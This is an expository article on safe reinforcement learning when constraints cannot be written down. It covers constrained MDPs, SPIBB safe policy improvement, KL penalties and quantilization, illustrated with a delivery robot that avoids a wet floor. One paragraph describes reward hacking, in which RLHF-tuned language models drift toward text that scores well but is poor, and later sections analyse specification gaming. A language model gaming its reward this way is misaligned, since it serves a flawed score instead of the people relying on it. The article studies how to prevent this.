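# Safe reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations when the constraints cannot be written down

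## What safe reinforcement learning asks for, and what an expert can give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably, respect safety constraints, or both, while it learns or once it is in use.

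Most safe reinforcement learning methods need someone to write the constraints down, and often nobody can. Instead, the designer has an expert, such as a driver or a warehouse worker, who does the task well and lets the designer record it but cannot state the rules behind the behaviour. The question is how far such recordings can replace written rules.

### States, policies, returns and demonstrations

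At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which holds whatever the problem description includes about the situation, such as position and speed. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. Together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, these elements form a Markov decision process.

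A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The return is the total, usually discounted, reward over an episode. Chance enters through both the policy and the environment, so one compares policies by their expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest $J(\pi)$ and stops there.

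A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions that an expert produced while doing the task acceptably. Papers define "acceptably" in different ways. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that each demonstration satisfies every constraint and comes within a fixed factor of the best trajectory that does so. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the expert's expected return under the true reward is at most a small amount $\epsilon$ below the best possible. The expert doesn't have to explain anything in either case, and a demonstration alone does not mark the actions the expert avoided as unacceptable or give the expert's reasons.

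### The constrained problem

The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard. Next to the reward, a CMDP has one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each a numerical measure of behaviour the designer does not want, and for each cost function a threshold $d_i$, the largest expected total the designer will allow. The problem becomes

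$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

The policies that meet all $m$ inequalities form the feasible set, and the solution is the best policy in that set.

A penalty subtracted from the reward is harder to set than a threshold, which is at least in the same units as the harm. Ray and colleagues point out that the designer cannot tell, before running the algorithm, what size of penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing at all.

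Because a CMDP sets thresholds on expected cost, its best policy may have to randomise, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Suppose a fast manoeuvre earns 10 and has a cost of 1, a slow one earns 6 and has no cost, and the threshold is 0.1. The best policy is to choose the fast manoeuvre one time in ten, for an expected return of 6.4. Its expected cost is 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint even though about one run in ten incurs the full cost.

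That is a soft constraint, because it limits the expected amount of violation. A CMDP of this kind therefore gives "only statistical safety guarantees" (*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025). A hard constraint may never be violated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gets both from the same formula by changing the threshold. The constraint is hard if the threshold is the smallest cost any trajectory can have, normally zero, and soft if the threshold is higher. This works because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every cost is zero, leaving aside events of probability zero.

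*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common forms of constraint. One caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Another, much stricter, requires the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability 1. The forms are related. For example, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so capping the expected number is a cautious substitute for capping the probability.

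With discounting, this doesn't hold exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total is a *discounted* probability of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the total instead of 1.

The form of constraint a designer needs depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors have a torque limit. Exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, so the constraint must hold at every step, not just on average. They add that such constraints are much harder for a learning system to meet, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism, such as a filter that blocks an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. But the filter also needs a definition of "unsafe", and all of these variants require somebody to have already written a cost function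 or a list of unsafe states.

### What a method takes in, and what it means by "safe"

A safe method may require a reward function, a cost function with its threshold, or a baseline policy, an existing policy that the learner must match, improve on or stay near. Some methods require all three. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, describe an algorithm that repeatedly improves the return, pulls the policy back towards a baseline, and then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. The baseline can come from demonstrations. They do not assume that it meets the limit, so their method uses demonstrations to speed up learning and relies on the written cost function for safety.

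Other methods do not need a cost function. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts from a fixed set of recorded transitions with their rewards, plus the baseline policy that produced them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates that policy from the data when people supervised the data collection and the policy is not available in explicit form. Huang and colleagues work without a known reward function, using a list of the features it depends on and an expert whose behaviour narrows down which reward functions are possible.

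Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and its meaning does shift with the inputs. In a CMDP a policy is safe when it stays within the cost limit, $J_c(\pi)\le d$. For Laroche and colleagues a policy $\pi$ is safe when it is no worse than the baseline $\pi_b$ in return, up to a small margin $\zeta$ and with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

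The probability is needed because a finite dataset leaves some doubt about how the environment behaves. Producing such a policy is called safe policy improvement, and the inequality includes no cost.

Huang and colleagues mean something else again. For them a policy is safe if it is robust to a wrong reward. They take the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions consistent with what the agent knows, for example from the expert's behaviour, and look for the policy whose worst case over that set is best:

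$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ J_r(\pi)$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. (Robust reinforcement learning more often refers to doubt about the transition probabilities, which is a separate problem.)

None of these properties guarantees the others. If the reward counts only travel time, a car that squeezes into smaller gaps than the human driver it replaces is no worse than its baseline, but it may well break every sensible rule about distance. A car that never leaves the slip road keeps its distance but earns a very low return. Ray and colleagues reject definitions based on return alone for this sort of reason, because a single fixed reward mixes up how well the agent does the task with how safely it does it. Their objection is weaker where the reward includes a realistic penalty for the harm, since a guarantee about return then covers the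 harm too, though only on average. But a designer who could set that penalty correctly would already know most of what is needed to write the constraint.

### Why the expert may be unable to write the constraint

Liu and colleagues use the example of a car merging onto a motorway. The driver has to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and that distance depends on the circumstances. A small gap is enough in decent weather with slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be larger in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic.

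The simplest written constraint sets one minimum distance for all conditions. A distance that suits a fast road in heavy rain will keep the car waiting on the slip road throughout rush hour, while one short enough for rush hour is dangerous in the rain. The designer needs a function, $g(\text{speed}, \text{traffic}, \text{weather})$, with a cost of 1 whenever the gap falls below $g$. A good driver finds an acceptable gap every time but could not write $g$, because she has never measured it and would struggle to say how many metres light rain adds at a given speed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to constraints that change over time, depend on context and are part of the expert's own experience.

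Setting the threshold is no easier, because for a soft constraint somebody has to decide how many near misses per thousand merges are acceptable, and skill at merging does not help with that decision.

The number of rules is also a problem. Chou and colleagues consider it impractical for a user to program into a robot every constraint it should obey across all its tasks. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and the rules they do write may be wrong. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function, where a designer can just as easily forget to penalise something harmful. They answer that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition will transfer between tasks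 better than a learned goal, since "do not hit people" applies whatever the robot is building. Constraint inference pursues the first idea by working out from demonstrations which restrictions the expert obeyed.

Written rules and demonstrations are both limited by what the state includes. If the car's state does not include the weather, no cost function on that state can express the driver's rule, and her gaps will seem to vary for no reason in the recordings.

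### The delivery robot

The merge is too complicated to work through by hand, so a smaller case is useful for comparing methods. A robot delivers parcels inside a building. The reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discounting, so the return is 10 minus the number of steps. Of the three possible routes, A is the shortest and crosses a wet floor, B follows the corridor, and C goes outside and around.

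| Route | Where it goes | Steps | Return | In the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over a wet floor | 4 | 6 | Never |
| B | Along the corridor | 6 | 4 | Always |
| C | Outside | 9 | 1 | Never |
| D (new building) | Over an unfamiliar surface | 5 | 5 | No recordings exist |

The expert, an employee who steers the robot by hand for a few weeks, always takes B. Her rule is "keep off wet floors", but she never states it, perhaps because it has not occurred to her that a robot would need to be told. If she had stated it, the designer could have written a cost of 1 for each step on a wet floor and a threshold of 0. Only B and C would satisfy that constraint, and B has the higher return, so her choice is optimal under a rule the designer has never seen.

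The designer has many recordings of the expert taking route B and a reward function with no term for floors. On each trip, the expert earns 2 points less return than she would on route A. She avoids A because its floor is wet and C only because it is slow. Neither route appears in the recordings, so they cannot be used to tell these two reasons apart.

The company then moves the robot to a new building, where it finds route D, which takes 5 steps and returns 5, one more than B. Route D crosses a surface that appears in none of the demonstrations. If the surface is as harmless as the corridor floor, a robot that avoids it loses a point on every delivery. But the surface might also be as slippery as the wet floor. This situation is common enough that Huang and colleagues designed their method partly for it. They want a policy that remains robust in a new environment with a few features absent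 from the training environment.

Any method for learning safe behaviour from this expert must therefore determine whether to reject A and how to handle D.

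## Turning demonstrations into a baseline policy and improving on it

The simplest way to use recordings of an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward or cost function. When there are few states, counting is enough. If the expert turned left on 90 of her 100 visits to a junction, the cloned policy turns left there with probability 0.9. In larger problems, a neural network learns to maximise the probability of the recorded actions.

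### Why small copying errors add up

The clone learns only from states the expert visited. One wrong action can take it to a state the recordings don't cover, where its next action is little better than a guess and may take it further away. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell turned this worry into a bound in 2010. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert $\pi_E$ at an average rate of $\epsilon$ over the states she visits. The chance that the clone makes its first mistake at a given step is at most its error rate at that step. After that mistake it can lose at most 1 per step, for at most $T$ steps. Adding this up over all $T$ steps gives

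$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_{\text{clone}})\ \le\ \epsilon T^2$$

With an average error rate of 0.001, a clone's loss over 1,000 steps is bounded by $0.001\times 1000^2=1000$. This bound is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 steps. A better proof would not tighten it much, because a clone that always errs on the first step and never again has the same average error rate, and it may lose everything if it cannot recover. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the bound falls to about 500, which is still half the maximum loss.

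The $T^2$ factor comes from assuming that the clone never recovers from a mistake. If it recovers within five steps of each mistake, the expected loss is only about $5\epsilon T=5$. The delivery robot's route B is six steps long, so at this error rate the clone makes a mistake on about 0.6% of trips. But if the mistake takes it onto the wet floor, no recording shows how to get off, because the expert never went there.

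### Improving only where there is enough data

Even a perfect clone is only as good as the expert. To do better, the designer needs a reward function, which the delivery company has. Adding the reward to each recorded step produces the kind of dataset that Laroche and colleagues start from.

The obvious next step is to estimate the environment from the data and compute the best policy for that estimate, which Laroche and colleagues call basic RL. This can be unreliable because a good baseline policy takes some actions very rarely, so even a large dataset may contain them only once or twice. If an action that usually fails succeeds on its one recorded attempt, the estimated model gives it a 100% chance of success, and the optimised policy relies on it.

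Their remedy is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It has four steps:

1. For every state $s$ and action $a$, count how many times $N(s,a)$ the pair occurs in the data.
2. Choose a threshold $N_\wedge$ and list every pair with a lower count.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities and average rewards from the observed frequencies.
4. Find the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, looking only at policies that give each listed pair exactly the probability the baseline gives it.

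In any one state, the rarely seen actions therefore keep their baseline probabilities, and the best of the well-tested actions takes all the rest. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
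| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but it has too few visits to trust the estimate, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 looks worst, and its probability stays at 0.1 for the same reason. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0, whereas basic RL would have put all the probability on action 4, for an estimated value of 4.0. The looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. It has no proof of safety, although it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

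For the original algorithm, Laroche and colleagues prove safe policy improvement, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$ and a margin of

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the return can take, and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated model. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, and the square-root term allows for errors in that model. Raising the threshold shrinks the square-root term, which tightens the guarantee, but it also leaves fewer places where the policy can change. With a high enough threshold, the algorithm returns the baseline.

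The proof treats the rarely seen pairs as part of the environment. The agent chooses only among well-tested actions, and whatever the baseline does between those choices counts as something that happens to the agent. The new policy and the baseline then differ only in decisions whose consequences appear many times in the data. The argument holds only if the baseline itself produced the data.

### How SPIBB performed

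Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid, where the agent has to reach the opposite corner but moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and recorded the average return, both overall and over the worst 1% of runs. Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. SPIBB was safe even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trajectories.

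A competing method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions from the reward, also did very well on average, but only with a penalty weight of 0.003. At 0.004 its policies ignored the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like basic RL.

They then collected the data with a policy that chose actions at random, and basic RL became safe with 100 trajectories. This means much of its earlier trouble came from data with too few examples of some actions. An expert who does the task the same way every time produces very few examples of any other way to act.

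The quality of the baseline also affects which algorithms are safe. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline from 10% to 90% of the way between random behaviour and the optimum. With the weakest baseline, basic RL was safe and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With the strongest, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. An expert is a strong baseline, so this result favours using SPIBB with expert demonstrations.

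For a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, a version of SPIBB used a neural network and replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. Without the constraint, the network's policies were much worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB improved on the baseline on average and in the worst 10% of 300 runs. The guarantee does not extend to this version, because the proof assumes a finite number of states and exact counts.

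### How many visits the guarantee needs

The thresholds in these experiments were mostly between 5 and 20 visits. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, worked out what threshold would make the guarantee useful. Their test problem, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. In it, a boater earns more the closer they stay to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over it.

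Nobody knows the predicted improvement before running the algorithm, so they left it out and solved the formula for the threshold:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

With $V_{\max}=20$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$ and a margin of $\zeta=8$, the fraction is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.8. The algorithm would need about 2.07 million visits to a state-action pair before it could change the policy there. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is what the formula gives for $\delta=0.95$, so they seem to have entered $1-\delta$ by mistake. It makes no difference to their conclusion.)

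A margin of 8 is also very loose. The baseline in this test earns 29.5, so the guarantee only keeps the new policy above 21.5, which is only slightly more than the 20.7 earned by choosing actions at random. When Scholl and colleagues tuned SPIBB for performance on the same problem, they set the threshold to 7.

Much of the required data comes from the term $2^{|S|}$, which allows for the possibility that an action could lead to any state at all. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, found a way to remove it. They replace each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions: did the agent land in state 1, and if not, in state 2, and so on. Each link has only two outcomes, which are much easier to estimate. The chain adds extra states, but these exist only in the proof and the algorithm does not change. The logarithm becomes

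$$\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

so the number of visits grows with the logarithm of the number of states, where before it grew in proportion to it. For Wet Chicken, this lowers the requirement from 2.07 to 1.18 million.

The new formula saves more data in larger problems. Wienhöft and colleagues consider a problem with 4 actions and returns of at most 1, and accept a loss of 0.1 with 90% confidence. With 100 states, the original formula requires about 100 million visits per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. They also derive a tighter bound from the exact distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, but even this requires more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice. The new bounds are more useful for setting thresholds. On the five-by-five grid, the tightest one let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data, for the same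 theoretical margin.

With realistic amounts of data, then, the case for SPIBB rests on how it performed in experiments.

### A budget in place of a threshold

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats an action with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for change in each state:

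$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ now stands for the budget, and $e(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about an action, which falls as one over the square root of the number of visits. Leaving out constants, an action with 100 visits has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an action with 4 visits has 0.5. Moving probability between these two actions uses up the budget at a rate of 0.6 per unit, so a budget of 0.12 allows a shift of 0.2. If both had 100 visits, the same budget would allow a shift of 0.6. Penalties on distance from the demonstrated policy also keep the learner close to the expert, but the distance this budget permits depends on the amount of data.

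The soft version beat the original on the random problems and on the helicopter, both on average and in the worst runs. However, its main proof of safety holds only if, on average, the uncertainty about the next state and action is at most $\kappa$ times the uncertainty about the current ones, where $\kappa<1/\gamma$.

Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose an action leads to one of two end states with equal probability. After the action has been taken 100 times, each end state has been visited about 50 times, so the uncertainty there is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ times as large as it is for the action. With $\gamma=0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05. They also searched the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used and found none where the assumption held with a discount factor above 0.6.

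Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average return in the data at least as high as the baseline's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return of any single run. The proof still assumes that the returns used for each estimate are independent.

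The repaired version needs much less data than SPIBB. For Wet Chicken, a budget of 0.01 gives the same margin of 8. After a million recorded steps, or 8,000 per pair on average, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, compared with 29.5 for the baseline and 43.1 for the best policy. A sharper estimate of uncertainty, which accounts for how much the returns vary, raised the worst-1% average to 35.4. The bound held in all 10,000 runs, but at 21.5 it was far below the policies' actual performance.

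### When the baseline is itself an estimate

All of these algorithms take the baseline policy as an input. When the baseline is a human expert, Simão and colleagues estimate her policy by counting:

$$\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of recorded visits to the state. They then run SPIBB with the clone as its baseline. The comparison is still with the real expert, so the margin needs an extra term for the cloning error:

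$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories, and $\delta'$ adds $2\delta'$ to the chance that the guarantee fails. No setting of the algorithm can reduce this term. Simão and colleagues point out that without it, one could assume an optimal expert had produced an empty dataset and expect to do as well as that expert. The term is also large enough that, on the five-by-five grid, reducing it to 0.1 with $\delta'=0.05$ would take about 25 million trajectories.

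In experiments, the loss was much smaller. On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 datasets of each size. The percentages are the share of policies that beat the true baseline's average of 2.27:

| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Beat baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Beat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone (neural network) | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
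| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, cloned baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft version, cloned baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Deep Q-learning, no baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With 10,000 steps, the soft version of SPIBB makes up for nearly all of the cloning error. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with a cloned baseline fails to beat the expert about four times in ten, which is too often to count as improvement "with high probability".

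The helicopter data came from a policy that deliberately randomised its actions, but human experts often don't randomise theirs. If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, the data contain only one action for that state, and SPIBB has no alternative to compare it with. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with their hand-written policy for Wet Chicken and solved it by making one action in ten random, which would be unsafe for an expert near a real waterfall.

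States the expert never entered are also a problem, because the counting formula would divide by zero there. Simão and colleagues therefore give every action in those states the same probability, and SPIBB copies these probabilities because the counts are zero. If the delivery robot strays into a part of the building that the recordings don't cover, it will follow the baseline by choosing its actions at random.

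### Coverage, return and the wet floor

If we apply SPIBB to the delivery robot with a threshold of 20, the robot stays on route B however long the algorithm runs. The expert always took route B, so at the junction the turn towards the wet floor has a count of zero. The cloned baseline gives that turn probability zero, and SPIBB copies this probability because the count is below the threshold.

The wet floor has nothing to do with this behavior, even though the robot seems to be obeying her rule. The robot avoids route C, which is only slow, for the same reason. It also avoids route D in the new building, provided its state describes the surroundings in a way that lets the old recordings apply there.

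Suppose the company adds recordings from a trainee who sometimes took the short cut, bringing the total to 1,000 trips, 950 along B and 50 along A. The turn towards A now has 50 visits, which is above the threshold. The estimated return is 6 for A and 4 for B, so SPIBB moves all the probability to A. The average return rises from the baseline's 4.1 to 6, which satisfies the guarantee, but the share of trips over the wet floor rises from 5% to 100%.

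If the trainee had taken A only ten times, the count would be below the threshold, and SPIBB would keep A at its baseline probability of 1%. The looser variant could lower that probability but wouldn't, because A looks better than B. Route D works the same way. After enough test trips, the robot adopts it because 5 exceeds 4, whether or not the surface is slippery.

More generally, suppose the expert gets the highest return she can while obeying a rule that the designer has never seen. If the rule doesn't lower her return, some policy with the highest possible return also obeys it. If the rule does lower her return, as the wet-floor rule does by 2 points per trip, every policy with the highest possible return breaks it. With enough data on every action, SPIBB moves toward such a policy, so better coverage brings the return closer to the optimum but removes the only thing that was protecting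 the rule. Versions that improve several objectives at once, or add a shield that blocks unsafe actions, would help only if somebody could write down the missing objective or the unsafe states.

### When the guarantee is the right one

None of this is a flaw if return is what matters. Laroche and colleagues had in mind systems that run on many devices and are hard to patch, or crop management, where a decision's results may take years to appear. The danger is that an update makes results worse and stays in use for a long time. If the reward measures those results properly, the operator wants a policy that does at least as well as the current system.

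The benchmarks also have no rules that the reward leaves out. The boat loses its position if it goes over the waterfall, and the helicopter gets −1 for flying too fast. The results are therefore evidence about return, but not about unstated constraints.

The guarantee also works for the robot if the reward includes the harm. If the robot slips on 15% of its trips over the wet floor and each slip subtracts 20 points, route A returns 3 on average, less than B's 4. About seven or eight of the trainee's 50 trips would include a slip, so SPIBB would detect that A is worse and keep the robot on B.

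Rare accidents are harder to guard against. If the robot slips once in 1,000 trips and each slip loses 5,000 points, route A returns only 1 on average. But there is a 95% chance that 50 trips contain no slip, in which case the estimated return is still 6 and SPIBB chooses A. Unlike a threshold of 20 visits, the formula allows for this, because the required number of visits rises with the square of $V_{\max}$. Here $V_{\max}$ rises from about 10 to about 5,000, so the required number of visits rises by a factor of 250,000.

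## Keeping the learner close to the demonstrated behaviour

SPIBB leaves the expert's route as soon as the data show that another route has a higher return. A learner that must stay close to the expert, however much data it has, would follow more of her unstated rules. If she almost never causes some kind of harm, a policy that behaves much like hers should rarely cause it either, even if nobody has specified the harm. This protection depends on how the designer measures closeness and how well the designer knows what the expert would do.

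### The KL penalty

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learner $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_b$, over one episode, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. If the learner always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time, that step adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. An action the baseline takes one time in a million adds 13.8 nats, and one it never takes makes the divergence infinite. The learner maximises either $J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, or $J(\pi)$ alone while keeping the divergence below a fixed limit.

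Developers use the same penalty to tune language models. They first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text, which amounts to behaviour cloning with the writers as experts. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's reward, often a score from a second model trained on people's judgements of earlier outputs. These scores are less reliable for text unlike those outputs, so the tuned model can drift towards poor text that scores well, a problem called reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common remedy, but one that also limits how much the policy can learn.

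### What a KL limit guarantees about one harmful event

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the baseline causes a particular harm during an episode, and $p$ the probability that the learner does. Sort all possible episodes into those with the harm and those without. This grouping can only lower the divergence, because it ignores any differences within each group. A budget of $K$ nats per episode therefore implies

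$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\ \le\ K$$

and, since the terms that involve only $p$ can lower the left side by at most $\log 2$,

$$p\ \le\ \frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p_0)}$$

Suppose the baseline causes the harm once in a million episodes and the budget is 5 nats. The second formula gives $5.69/13.8=0.412$, and solving the first one exactly gives 0.411. A policy can stay within the budget and still cause the harm in about 41% of episodes.

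The 41% bound cannot be improved when the learner's own choices decide whether the harm happens. The learner can then copy one of the baseline's harmful episodes 41% of the time and one of its harmless episodes otherwise, which uses exactly 5 nats. Maximising reward pushes the learner towards the harmful episodes whenever they earn more.

A more careful expert hardly improves the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on $p_0$ only through its logarithm. If the expert causes a harm once in a billion episodes, the limit still allows the learner to cause it in 27% of episodes. Keeping the once-in-a-million harm below one in ten thousand would require a budget of about 0.00036 nats, and the learner could then depart from the baseline in only slightly more than 1% of episodes.

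With a penalty instead of a budget, the best policy multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on tuning image generators, uses this formula to explain reward hacking. If the delivery robot's baseline is the trainee's recordings, 5% of baseline trips cross the wet floor on route A. Route A returns 2 points more than B, so its odds rise by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The robot therefore takes A on 28% of trips with $\beta=1$ and on 74% with $\beta=0.5$.

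### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her method, quantilization, ranks everything the baseline might do by expected reward, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks from that fraction at random, in the baseline's own proportions. Each option then has either probability zero or at most $1/q$ times its baseline probability. The same holds for any event:

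$$p\ \le\ \frac{p_0}{q}$$

With $q=0.01$, the once-in-a-million harm happens at most once in ten thousand episodes.

| How often the baseline causes the harm | KL budget of 5 nats allows | Quantilization with $q=0.01$ allows |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 episodes | 80% | 10% |
| Once in a million | 41% | 0.01% |
| Once in a billion | 27% | 0.00001% |

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the baseline is $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats, which nearly uses up the same budget, so it is no closer to the baseline by that measure. However, it limits how much more frequent any episode can become, to 100 times its baseline frequency. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of that ratio, so it can allow the harmful episodes to become 410,000 times as frequent.

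The bound also applies to costs. According to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times the baseline's expected cost, and no other strategy with the same cap does better. The designer does not need to know what the cost is, only that the baseline rarely incurs it. The trainee's recordings do not meet that condition. With $q=0.5$ the robot crosses the wet floor on 10% of trips, and with $q=0.05$ it crosses on every trip.

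### What quantilization costs in performance

A quantilizer cannot do better than the baseline's best behaviour. If the expert's returns are normally distributed, the top 1% of her episodes average 2.7 standard deviations above her mean, and the top 10% average 1.8. If she always does the same thing, as on route B, the quantilizer has nothing to select from and copies her.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, weighs the gain against the risk by splitting true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrator's performance by at most $k$ on average, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average written reward minus $k/q$.

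Suppose the once-in-a-million harm is as bad as losing 5,000 standard deviations of return, so that $k=0.005$. With $q=0.01$, the gain is 2.7 and the largest expected loss is 0.5, which leaves a guaranteed improvement of about 2.2 over the expert's average written reward. With $q=0.001$, the gain rises to 3.4 but the largest expected loss rises to 5, so the guaranteed result is worse than the expert's. A designer who doesn't know $k$ can't find the best $q$ this way.

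The assumption that the hidden part is never positive also matters. Suppose that on one trip in a hundred the employee stops to clean the robot's wheels, which prevents a breakdown months later. Those trips have low returns, so a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ never makes them. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising the written reward.

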